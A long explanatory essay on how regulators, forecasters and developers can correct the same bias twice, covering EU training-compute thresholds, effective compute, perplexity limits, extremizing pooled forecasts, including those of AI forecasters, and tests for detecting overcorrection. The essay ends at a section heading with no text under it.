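Suppose policy staff want to adjust the EU threshold for one year of progress. They divide it by 16, the low end of the newer estimate. A colleague then divides the result by 5, having read that post-training improves a model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. The combined factor is 80, which counts part of the gain twice. Dividing by 5 would have been appropriate if the staff had first divided the threshold only by 3, to account for pre-training progress. The combined factor would then have been 15, close to the newer estimate's single factor of 16.

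The table applies these factors to 10^25. The last column shows how many of the Commission's eight small models would exceed the new threshold.

| Adjustment for one year | Combined factor | New threshold | Small models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10^25 | 0 |
| Pre-training | 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0 |
| Pre-training, then post-training | 15 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 0 |
| Both in one estimate | 16 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 1 |
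| Both in one estimate, then post-training again | 80 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 6 |

The Commission chose these eight models as examples of ordinary general-purpose models. After an 80-fold cut in the threshold, regulators would presume that six of them were among the most advanced in the world. The example is hypothetical, but each step would look reasonable to the person taking it.

The second adjustment doesn't always fully duplicate the first. Some of the fivefold gain may come from tools that users add later, which the December estimate would miss if researchers tested models without them. The estimate may also miss gains from computation at the time of use. In AISI's hacking tests, some tasks took tens of millions of tokens, far more than a typical benchmark allows. Only the gain beyond the benchmark's token limit is missing from the estimate. But if part of the yearly gain comes from distillation,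 in which small models learn from large ones, a regulator who lowered the threshold to account for that gain and then began counting the large models' training compute would correct for distillation twice.

The rates also go out of date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. An older rate may therefore need an extra adjustment for post-training, while a rate fitted to recent models probably doesn't.

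### A tenfold cut based on current models

Anthropic has made a proposal of this kind. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including models that had advanced the state of the art. McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and that the rules had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because of it. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

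In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN, a user of the forum LessWrong, noted a clarification that the figure includes post-training. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

This evidence comes from models that Anthropic trained with 2026 methods, so a tenfold cut based on it already accounts for all progress up to 2026 in both pre-training and post-training. A legislator who adopted 10^25 for this reason and then divided it by 3 for better algorithms would correct for some of that progress twice. The second cut would be justified only as an allowance for progress after 2026, and the legislator would need to label it that way so that nobody made the same allowance again at the next review.

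The direction of a correction can also depend on what the threshold is for. If legislators want to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission does not consider this a fixed level. If a new method makes every developer's training three times as efficient, the same models are still the most advanced, and the threshold doesn't need to move. If leading developers also train with more computation, it may need to rise. The Commission can adjust the figure for better algorithms or more efficient hardware so that it continues to "reflect the state of the art", which could mean raising or lowering it.

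### Should the law count effective compute?

Effective compute offers a way to avoid repeated amendments. Instead of lowering the threshold each year, regulators would multiply each model's computation by a factor for better methods. Anthropic's old 6x buffer was expressed in this unit. If *C* is the computation a model used, *A* the factor for better methods and *T* the original threshold, the model is over the limit when

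*AC > T*

This is the same as *C > T/A*, so multiplying the computation and lowering the threshold are the same correction. Applying both gives *C > T/A²*, which effectively makes the threshold 9 times lower instead of 3 when *A* is 3, and 256 times lower instead of 16 when *A* is 16.

Adjusting compute for training efficiency would suit a law aimed at a fixed level of danger. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, using methods three times as efficient as the reference, would count as 1.5 × 10^25, and regulators could require tests without waiting for new legislation. The adjustment could also capture differences between developers. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If so, a threshold in raw operations would understate its models' capabilities.

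But the factor is far harder to establish than the number of operations. Published estimates for a single year run from 3 to 60, while the Commission expects developers to know their raw computation within 30%. An industry average would miss the differences between developers that make the measure attractive. To set a factor for each developer, regulators would have to examine secret training methods, and each developer would have a reason to understate its progress.

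Timing is a further obstacle. The Commission expects developers to estimate their computation before the main training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Developers can plan how many operations to use, but they may not know how much a new method has helped until the model is finished, when it would be simpler to test the model directly.

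For now, raw operations look like the better legal measure, with the threshold changed occasionally and a note of which kinds of progress each change covers. Effective compute is more useful inside a company, where staff can see the methods and revise the adjustment factor.

### Limits based on perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a different measure, *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower score means better predictions. Developers calculate it during pre-training, and its logarithm is the *pretraining loss*. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki also released OpenAI's figures. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, they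 fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea of limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not suggest where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

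Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit needs no correction for the threefold yearly gain in pre-training. Better pre-training methods lower a model's loss, and with it the perplexity, so the measurement already includes the gain. An official who carried the correction over from compute thresholds would count the gain twice.

Loss does not capture post-training, which is a large omission. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply dated 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights a comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A Chinese commentary on Kaplan's reply, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活,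 2026), adds GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable and had a loss of about 0.90.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's figures as showing little change in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If so, a perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of the company's progress in that period.

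Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers a measurement of how large the correction should be. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on Epoch AI's index to the underlying model's perplexity and the release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best scores among such models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (a range of 35% to 75%) did not show up in perplexity.

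Officials who wanted to hold ability constant would therefore tighten a perplexity limit each year by the equivalent of 6.9 points. If they used the full 13.3 points by which models improve each year, they would correct again for the 6.4 points that perplexity already reflects. The 6.9-point adjustment is a residual correction, though Ivanov was unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. The figure would also change under a limit, since developers unable to improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised this concern about reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

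The score also needs a correction for how models divide text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. This makes each token easier to predict and lowers the score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. One divides it into 200 tokens and scores 1.0, while the other uses 250 and scores 0.8. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead gives both models the same score. But if a developer has already converted its score of 0.8 to 1.0 and an auditor multiplies it by 1.25 again, the resulting score of 1.25 makes the model look weaker than it is and the limit too lenient.

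Critics worried that OpenAI had measured perplexity on code, on which newer models train more heavily, but Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and other text.

Cheating is harder to correct for. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect subtler versions and want auditors to inspect the training methods and data, and perhaps to retrain a model briefly to bring out what it can do. That retraining would replace a correction for cheating, so an auditor who also tightened the limit because developers cheat would be correcting twice, the same problem that arises with uplift factors in capability tests.

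Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, but they would add a limit on algorithmic progress. Under a perplexity limit alone, companies could keep discovering better methods without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit was relaxed. Although the two limits look alike, the first covers the models companies train and the second covers knowledge they hold in reserve.

### Too low or too high?

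A threshold that is too low makes ordinary developers run evaluations, report incidents and tighten security, which are duties meant for the most advanced developers. A developer that contests its status must still meet these duties while the Commission considers its arguments. The Commission also has to examine each case, give reasons and hear the developer before rejecting its claim. If the developers of six of the eight small models in the earlier example contested their status, officials would be studying models with a few billion parameters at most instead of the newest and strongest ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser feared that uneven caution about chemicals would misdirect attention in the same way.

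A threshold that is too high can exempt dangerous models from scrutiny. McCandlish's disclosure is the best available evidence of how many models a threshold could miss. If 10^26 had been the only test, most of the year's Claude models would have fallen below it. Some might also fall below 10^25, since many used considerably less than 10^26, but Anthropic has not published exact figures.

Defenders of low thresholds reply that computation is only a first filter, so the threshold can be low if a later check can exempt models that it wrongly includes. Under the AI Act, a developer above the threshold can use benchmark results to argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a capable model that is below it. A lower threshold also doesn't multiply the safety margins that developers apply in their tests, because it determines only which models need testing.

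The reply is sound as long as the later check is independent of the filter, but the guidelines leave some doubt about this. When the Commission assesses a developer's objection, it will consider how far the model's computation exceeds the threshold. A model that took 10^24 operations is now at a tenth of the EU threshold. After the 80-fold cut, it would be at eight times the threshold, and that excess would count against the developer in the later check too. An overcorrection in the filter could therefore carry over into the check that is supposed to catch it.

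A developer's duties begin immediately for a model above the threshold, but for a model below it they begin only after the Commission has noticed the model, designated it and notified the developer. A dangerous model could do harm before then. This is a reason to set the threshold somewhat low, but not to stack several allowances for the same progress or set each at its most cautious value, which would compound the conservatism.

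## Combined forecasts: when adjusting for missing information goes too far

Training computation helps regulators choose which models to examine, but they may also consult forecasters to judge how likely a model is to cause harm. In the opening example, an analyst thought the forecasters' average of 20% was too close to 50% and extremized it to 12%. This adjustment makes sense only if nobody has already made it. Nobody can tell from the 20% alone whether the forecasters had learned to give more extreme probabilities, the averaging method had removed some of the bias, or the analyst had started from a published figure that its publisher had already extremized.

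### Why averages are too timid

Analysts usually extremize on the scale of *log odds*. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, and the natural logarithm of 7/3 is about 0.85. On this scale 50% is zero and 30% is −0.85. If *p* is the combined probability and *d* the extremizing factor, the adjusted probability *q* satisfies

log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *d* × log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a larger factor moves every probability further from 50%.

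Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, argued that averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50% because of random error and missing information. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, a forecaster who should say 95% has much more room to err downwards than upwards, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Each forecaster has also seen only part of the evidence and allows for that by staying closer to 50%. The group as a whole has seen more, so its combined forecast should be further from 50% than its typical member's.

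Random error pulls a plain average of probabilities towards 50%, but not a median, and arguably not an average of log odds. Missing information pulls all three towards 50%. An analyst who tunes a correction factor on plain averages therefore corrects for both problems, and the factor becomes too large if a colleague later switches to medians or log odds.

Suppose the evidence justifies 95%, and two forecasters make equal and opposite errors in log odds, so one says 81% and the other 98.8%. Their plain average is 90%, and multiplying its log odds by about 1.35 brings it back to 95%. Averaging their log odds gives 95% without any factor. If the colleague switches to averaging log odds and keeps the 1.35, the forecast rises to 98%, and the stated chance that the event won't happen falls from one in 20 to about one in 54. The switch had already corrected the forecast, although the colleague may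 not have thought of it as a correction.

### How much information do the forecasters share?

The right correction for missing information depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. A forecaster who sees the flip should put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If two forecasters both say 2/3 after watching the same flip, the combined forecast should stay at 2/3. If they watched separate flips of the same coin, it should be 4/5. This means multiplying the log odds of their forecast by 1 for a shared flip and by 2 for separate flips. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so the correct factor can't be worked out from their forecasts alone.

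Satopää and colleagues extended this to a general model. They imagine the evidence as a large pool of tiny particles, some in favour of the event and some against, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the particles and reports the probability that follows from it. When *N* forecasters each see a fraction *δ* of the pool, and any two of them share a fraction *λ* of what they see, the best factor is

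*γ*√(1 − *δ*) / √(1 − *γδ*), where *γ* = *N*/((*N* − 1)*λ* + 1)

The factor applies on a scale based on the normal curve, which behaves much like log odds. The table gives a worked example with ten forecasters who each see a twentieth of the evidence and whose combined forecast is 70%.

| Share of evidence that any two have in common | Best factor | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.26 | 96% |
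| 50% | 1.86 | 84% |
| 75% | 1.30 | 75% |
| 90% | 1.10 | 72% |
| 100% | 1 | 70% |

If forecasters exchange evidence before they answer, each forecast already reflects what the others know, so their average needs less extremizing. A factor tuned on people who worked alone will correct for ignorance that the conversation has already removed. Satopää and colleagues note that the average forecast of a team of *superforecasters*, people selected for their record in forecasting tournaments, often needs little or no extremizing. They attribute this to superforecasters knowing a great deal and working in groups.

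### A factor for when the overlap is unknown

An analyst who doesn't know the overlap can look for a factor that does tolerably well whatever it is. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derived one by imagining an adversary who chooses the forecasters' information to make the result as bad as possible. Their rule takes the average forecast and moves it away from the *prior*, the estimate that someone would make before hearing from any expert:

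combined estimate = prior + *d* × (average − prior)

The factor *d* rises with the number of experts, from about 1.29 for two to 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, for large groups. In one of the paper's examples, the best factor for ten experts would be 10 if their information were independent and 1 if it were identical, so *d* is a compromise between these extremes.

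Neyman and Roughgarden measure how much a combined forecast reduces squared error relative to the prior, as a percentage of the reduction that someone with all the experts' information could achieve. With five experts, a plain average is guaranteed to achieve at least 34% of that reduction, and the extremized average at least 41%. No method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 36%.

These figures assume that the experts' information overlaps in such a way that when two groups both learn what one more expert knows, neither group becomes worse at predicting the other's opinion. The condition fails if two experts each see one random bit and the question is whether the bits differ. Each expert can only forecast 50%, and extremizing two forecasts of 50% cannot recover the answer, even though the two bits together determine it. The analyst must also know the prior. The proof covers linear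 adjustments to estimates of quantities, so its guarantee does not extend to using 1.73 on log odds.

Neyman and Roughgarden open with an example about economic growth. The historical average is 3%, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, which average 1.3%. The correction multiplies the distance between that average and the historical 3% by a factor of about 1.42 for three experts, which lowers the estimate to 0.6%. If a second analyst applies the same factor to the result, the forecast changes from slow growth to a recession, at −0.3%.

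The choice of prior can reverse the direction of the adjustment. Suppose a pooled forecast is 45%, on a site where 36% of questions have resolved as "yes". Multiplying its log odds by 1.73 moves it away from 50%, to 41%. Using the same factor to move it away from the 36% base rate raises it to 52%. Two analysts who report that they "extremized by 1.73" may have moved the same forecast in opposite directions.

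### What a second correction costs

Suppose a pool of forecasts gives 70%, and the correct adjustment multiplies the log odds by 1.73. One analyst applies it and gets 81%. Another mistakes the 81% for a raw average, applies the adjustment again and gets 93%. The penalty for this error depends on the scoring rule. The *log score* is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better for both. If 81% is right, the expected losses beyond those of an 81% forecast are as follows.

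| Corrections | Forecast | Extra log loss | Extra Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.033 | 0.0126 |
| One | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 93% | 0.069 | 0.0130 |

Correcting twice is about twice as bad as not correcting at all when measured by the log score, but the two mistakes are almost equally bad by the Brier score, which penalises overconfidence less. An organisation that tracks only Brier scores could therefore underestimate the harm of correcting twice.

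The overshoot is larger than the original error because the correction is a multiplier. The first correction adds 0.62 to the log odds, and the second adds 1.07 because it multiplies an already enlarged number. If the correct factor is *d*, the overshoot from applying it twice is *d* times as large as the undershoot from leaving it out. By contrast, when two layers each add the same number of points to a test score, the final error is as large as the original one.

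Using log odds also makes a repeated correction hard to notice, because the forecast stays below 100% however often people apply the correction. Neyman and Roughgarden's straight-line rule, with a prior of 50%, would turn 70% into 85% and, applied a second time, into an impossible 110%.

The board's analyst moved the forecast from 20% to 12%, which corresponds to an extremizing factor of about 1.44. A second analyst who repeated the adjustment would report 5%. This double count is more worrying than duplicated corrections to test scores and thresholds, which make a model look more dangerous than it is, because extremizing an unlikely danger twice makes the model look safer than it is. Supporters of layered caution therefore have no reason to tolerate this overlap unless the forecast is above 50%.

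### Tests on human forecasters

Satopää and colleagues tested their model on the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament on international politics. They took forecasts by 44 superforecasters on 123 questions, using the latest forecast each person made in a question's first three days. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.132, and the average of log odds had 0.128. Their model, which estimated the overlap from the forecasts themselves and needed no past results, reached 0.123. Almost half of the improvement over the plain average therefore came from averaging log odds instead of probabilities, without any extremizing.

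Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have argued over whether extremizing helps there. On 899 resolved questions, averaging log odds with more weight on recent forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.116, and extremizing with a factor of 1.55 improved it to 0.111. Sceptics objected that the factor came from the same questions it was tested on, and that everyone already knew the site's forecasters had been too timid in the past. On roughly the latest 200 questions, they found that a factor tuned on the preceding 100 did barely better than not extremizing.

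Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, which involves no tuning, also scored 0.111 on log odds. Using the site's 36% base rate as the prior lowered this to 0.106, though nobody could have known the exact rate beforehand. The theory therefore answers part of the complaint about hindsight. A stronger objection is that Metaculus forecasters, who share information because they can see each other's forecasts, had reduced their own timidity over about five years. A community that learns from its record is itself a layer of correction, so a fixed factor would keep correcting for a habit that its members were losing. Defenders replied that such habits change slowly enough for recent questions to be a fair guide to the next ones, which is an argument for refitting the factor regularly.

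Metaculus also published its own combined prediction, which scored 0.111 on the 774 questions where it was available. It did about as well as the extremized averages, so an analyst who extremized it further might have found no underconfidence left to correct.

### AI forecasters that hedge

Language models can now produce forecasts in large numbers, but these forecasts can be too cautious for another reason. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report in *AIA Forecaster* that models hedge, for example by answering 60% when the real probability is 85%. They suspect that training on human preferences causes this. In their system, several agents search the news separately, and a supervising model resolves their disagreements. The system then multiplies the log odds of the result by √3, a factor they took from Neyman and Roughgarden to avoid tuning one on their test questions.

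On one set from ForecastBench, a standard collection of forecasting questions, the plain average of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140. Applying the factor lowered this to 0.1076. Applying the same factor to an average of log odds gave 0.1085, which is slightly worse. Too much extremizing is probably not the reason, even though averaging log odds may already have corrected some of the underconfidence, because the full system would have scored best with a factor of 2.27. The superforecasters' own predictions would have scored best with a factor of 1.72, although superforecaster teams have been observed to need little extremizing, so a forecaster's reputation is evidently not a reliable guide to how much extremizing is needed.

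A year later, the same laboratory tested the factor of √3 on forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 newer questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that it made the Brier score 1.7% worse. The prompt had warned the model against overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging. Extremizing also made related forecasts less consistent. For example, if three exclusive outcomes have probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, a factor of 1.73 turns them into 67%, 8% and 8%, which add up to only 83%. The factor overcorrected these forecasts, but this doesn't prove that the same bias was corrected twice. The newer model may have hedged less, or the questions may have been harder to be confident about.

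Some groups of models are already too confident. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) covers 15 models, ten of them cloud models. On 94 questions screened for leaked answers, the cloud models' plain average had a Brier score of 0.312 and their average log odds had a score of 0.360, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Averaging log odds did worse because it preserved more of the models' overconfidence. Extremizing the forecasts would probably have made the scores worse still.

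Developers can also recalibrate each model's forecasts before pooling, usually by *Platt scaling*, which uses past questions to fit an adjustment to the log odds. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) compares this with averaging repeated answers from the same model. The table shows those results alongside results for the fixed factor. Each row uses a different question set, so figures are comparable only within a row.

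| Forecasts | Uncorrected | Averaged only | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, single answers | 0.146 | 0.143 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, single answers | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.139 |
| AIA Forecaster, ten runs averaged, factor √3 | – | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |
| AIA Forecaster, ten runs averaged, scaling fitted to older questions | – | 0.1140 | 0.1104 |
| GPT-5.1 with search, factor √3 | 0.152 | – | 0.154 |

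Recalibrating single answers helped both models much more than averaging did. A developer might reasonably recalibrate each forecast and then extremize the pooled forecast as well, since hedging and missing information are different problems. Whether this double-counts a correction depends on which forecasts the developer used to choose the extremizing factor.

In the coin example, suppose two models watch separate flips, and each should forecast 67% but gives a hedged 60%. Multiplying each forecast's log odds by 1.71 restores the 67%, and doubling the average log odds then gives the correct 80%. A team that studied only the hedged forecasts would find that the average needs a factor of 3.42, which corrects for both the hedging and the missing information. If a second team recalibrates the single forecasts and the first team keeps its 3.42, the combined forecast is 91%. A factor has the same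 effect whether it is applied before or after averaging the log odds, so moving a correction to another layer doesn't prevent the duplication.

The pooling method may already include the extra factor. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined pairs of AI forecasters by learning a weight for each from past questions. The weights don't have to add up to 1. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.8 on log odds turn two forecasts of 70% into 81%, because they add up to 1.7 and so extremize the average by that factor. An analyst who sees the result as a weighted average might extremize it again. Peng and colleagues also found that recalibrating individual models couldn't generally account for the gains from pooling, which is a reason to keep both steps as long as someone fits them jointly.

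Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, offers some evidence that forecasts need less correction when the model already has more information. Murphy measured accuracy on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling added 1.48 points when the prompt left out the current prediction market price, but only 0.72 when the prompt included it. Murphy suggests that the price was informative enough to reduce the need for calibration. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, recalibration brought no clear overall gain. A correction factor chosen for a model without market prices could therefore be too large once a developer adds them.

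Even a software fault can create a bias that someone later corrects twice. In Murphy's system, a run that fails because of a network timeout counts as 50%. If four runs return 95% and the fifth fails, the plain average is 86%, and a factor of about 1.6 would restore it to 95%. An analyst who tuned a factor on such data would be correcting for the failures without knowing it. Once an engineer fixed the timeouts, the same factor would turn 95% into 99%.

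Extremizing can also cancel a safety margin. Murphy's agents cannot submit a probability above 98% or below 2%, which limits the loss from a rare surprise. Multiplying the log odds by 1.73 afterwards turns 98% into 99.9%. If the event then doesn't happen, the log loss is 6.7 instead of 3.9. To keep such a limit, developers have to apply it after the last correction.

### Forecasts of AI progress

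Readers of long-range AI forecasts have fewer chances to check a correction against results, so they depend more on knowing which corrections the forecasters have already made. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates how much effective compute it would take to train an AI whose scientific work people could not distinguish from an expert's. It then forecasts when developers could afford that much. The method gives a rough upper bound, because someone may find a way that takes less compute than training a model to imitate people.

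Epoch AI's method gives an upper bound on the compute required, and a documented adjustment allows for this by scaling the distribution of requirements by 5/7 around 10^25 operations. Applied to the exponents, this lowers a requirement of 10^32 to 10^30. A hypothetical reader who knows about the upper bound but not the adjustment might move the forecast earlier for the same reason. Repeating the 5/7 adjustment would lower the requirement to about 10^28.6, some 27 times lower. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, the double count would bring the forecast forward by about 18 months.

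Epoch AI also adjusted the model in the other direction. It reduced the probability that around 10^25 operations are enough for transformative AI, because no training run of that size had produced it. A reader who pushes the forecast later because "it hasn't happened yet" repeats that adjustment. Someone who made both mistakes might end up near the original forecast by luck and feel reassured by the agreement.

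Whether a reader's adjustment duplicates one already in the model can depend on the date of the version. According to Epoch AI's change log, the model began to take the upper bound into account more explicitly on 31 July 2023. Readers who were used to adjusting the older forecasts themselves needed to reconsider at that point.

Until January 2024, Epoch AI's published curve assumed that transformative AI would arrive by 2100. Epoch AI then removed that assumption, and its page now gives an 85% chance of arrival by 2050 and 91% by 2100. With the assumption still in place, the same results would have appeared as 93% by 2050. A careful reader would have multiplied that 93% by 0.91 to allow for the chance of no arrival this century, which gives 85%. Multiplying the current 85% by 0.91 gives 77%, which allows for that chance twice.

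Some overlap could arise inside the model itself. Epoch AI set several inputs by polling its own staff, including how many times more text human judges need than an ideal judge to recognise a machine's writing. If some staff gave lower answers because they thought the whole method overestimated the requirements, the 5/7 adjustment would partly repeat their caution. Nothing in Epoch AI's account suggests that they did. Whoever designs such a poll can prevent the problem by telling participants which corrections will be applied later.

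Anyone who pools several people's forecasts of AI progress needs to take the same care. Experts who have read the same few models share much of their evidence, so by Satopää and colleagues' reasoning their average needs only a small extremizing factor. If each expert has also adjusted a published forecast for the same reason, they share that error too, and averaging won't remove it, while extremizing may enlarge it.

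## How to detect an overcorrection

There are five practical ways to detect an overcorrection. Each either compares the pipeline's output with something closer to the truth or changes the pipeline to see what happens. Inspecting the final number isn't enough, because a forecast of 5% looks the same whether an analyst extremized it once or twice.

### Test 1: regress the error on the source of the bias

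An analyst can detect overcorrection using a set of cases whose correct values are known. For each case, the analyst subtracts the correct value from the pipeline's final number, then plots the remaining error against whatever caused the bias, such as response length. A slope with the same sign as the original bias means the corrections were too small, and a slope with the opposite sign means they were too large.

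To detect an overcorrection, the analyst has to plot the error, not the score. In the earlier reward-model example, calibration made the slope of the scores zero, which looks like success, but the slope of the error was −0.2.

When nobody can measure quality, it may be possible to hold it fixed. Fein and colleagues did this with their padded maths answers and found that an older reward model favoured length and several newer ones penalised it. On a broad set of questions, however, the scores of all five models rose with length. The correlation was 0.61 for the older model and 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer ones. An analyst with only those figures might have added a length penalty to models that already penalised length. When Fein and colleagues partly repaired the overcorrection in one newer model, its raw correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44, which would have looked to that analyst like a stronger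 bias towards length.

Pooling different questions can mislead in the same way, as it did with Huang and colleagues' calibration on AlpacaEval. Fein and colleagues found that, among answers to the same question, the correlation had an average strength of 0.12 with the calibration and 0.10 without it.

To check forecasts for overcorrection, the analyst uses resolved questions to fit the log odds of the event as a linear function of the log odds of the forecast. The slope should be 1, and a lower slope means the forecasts are too extreme. If the right extremizing factor was 1.73 and two analysts each applied it, the slope will be 1/1.73, or about 0.58.

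Trying the correction at several strengths also helps. *Unlocking the Critic* reports two settings between no length correction and the full one. Answers became 4% shorter at the weaker setting and 13% longer at the stronger one. A trainer who wanted to keep length the same would choose a strength slightly above the weaker setting.

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish corrections that are too large from corrections that remove something people value. Reducing the correction's strength fixes the first problem but generally not the second. If quality rises and then falls as the correction gets stronger, the full correction was too large. If quality falls from the start, the correction is probably aimed at the wrong thing.

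The test fails when the source of the bias doesn't vary. For example, a developer that always tests with the same token budget can't measure a slope.

### Test 2: switch the corrections off

The analyst runs the pipeline four times: with neither correction, with each one alone, and with both. Suppose a measurement is 10 points too high, and two teams each derive a correction from the raw data, one subtracting 9 points and the other 11. The table shows the error that remains after each run and compares this case with two harmless ones.

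| Corrections switched on | Same bias corrected twice | Second correction refitted after the first | Two separate biases of about 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +10 | +10 | +20 |
| First only | +1 | +1 | +11 |
| Second only | −1 | −1 | +9 |
| Both | −10 | 0 | 0 |

When two corrections double-count the same bias, either one is almost enough alone, and using both leaves an error as large as the original in the opposite direction. Both are needed when they correct separate biases, because each alone leaves about half of the error.

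Image classifiers are often overconfident. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) tested two remedies, separately and together. An *ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks. *Mixup* trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels, so that it learns to make less confident predictions. Each was known to improve calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Together they improved accuracy but made the classifiers underconfident, more so than Mixup alone did. Wen and colleagues suggest that once an ensemble has accounted for uncertainty, the blended labels may correct for overconfidence that is no longer there.

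They could see the overcorrection only because they plotted accuracy minus confidence. The standard measure of calibration error ignores the sign of that difference, so it gives the same result for a classifier that is 5 points overconfident and one that is 5 points underconfident.

*Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) ran a much larger comparison of methods for making predictions fairer to different groups of people. It used two methods for the data, four for training and three for the model's outputs. Each stage could also be left uncorrected, which gave 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 pipelines, and these were run on four datasets. One correction produced fairer results than two in 44% of comparisons. Three corrections were no more likely than two to come out fairer, and did worse on measures of predictive performance 75% of the time. But the study compared most gaps between groups by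 absolute size, so a reversed gap would have looked the same as one that had only shrunk.

Switching off a multiplier in a spreadsheet takes seconds, but removing a correction made during training requires retraining the model. This may be impossible if the team made the correction by curating its data and didn't keep the original. Testing every combination also doubles the number of runs with each added correction, so five corrections need 32 runs. Without some known answers, the runs show how far each correction moves the result but not how far it should move it.

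### Test 3: refit the second correction

Here the analyst leaves the first correction on and re-estimates the second from the corrected output. In the example, the second team originally subtracted 11 points. If it now finds a bias of only 1 point, its correction was almost entirely a duplicate. If it still finds 11, it is correcting for something else. A negative result means the first correction was already too large.

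Wen and colleagues built a version of this test into training. After each pass through the training data, they checked whether the classifier was overconfident or underconfident about each class of image, and applied Mixup only to the classes on which it was overconfident. Cars and ships received Mixup in less than 10% of the passes, and cats and dogs in more than 80%. With one type of ensemble, this cut the calibration error to less than a fifth of what ordinary Mixup produced, and accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points.

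The analyst needs cases that the first team didn't use to fit its correction. If the team fitted it to 50 examples, the average error on those 50 will be close to zero even if the correction works badly on other cases, so a second correction fitted to the same 50 will appear redundant.

Correlated causes can also make a separate correction look like a partial duplicate. In the earlier cosmology example, an effect appeared to be 1.5 when researchers fitted it alone but only 0.75 when they fitted it second, even though the two effects were distinct. An effect that shrinks almost to zero is therefore much stronger evidence of duplication than one that shrinks partially.

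### Test 4: plant a bias or hide a capability

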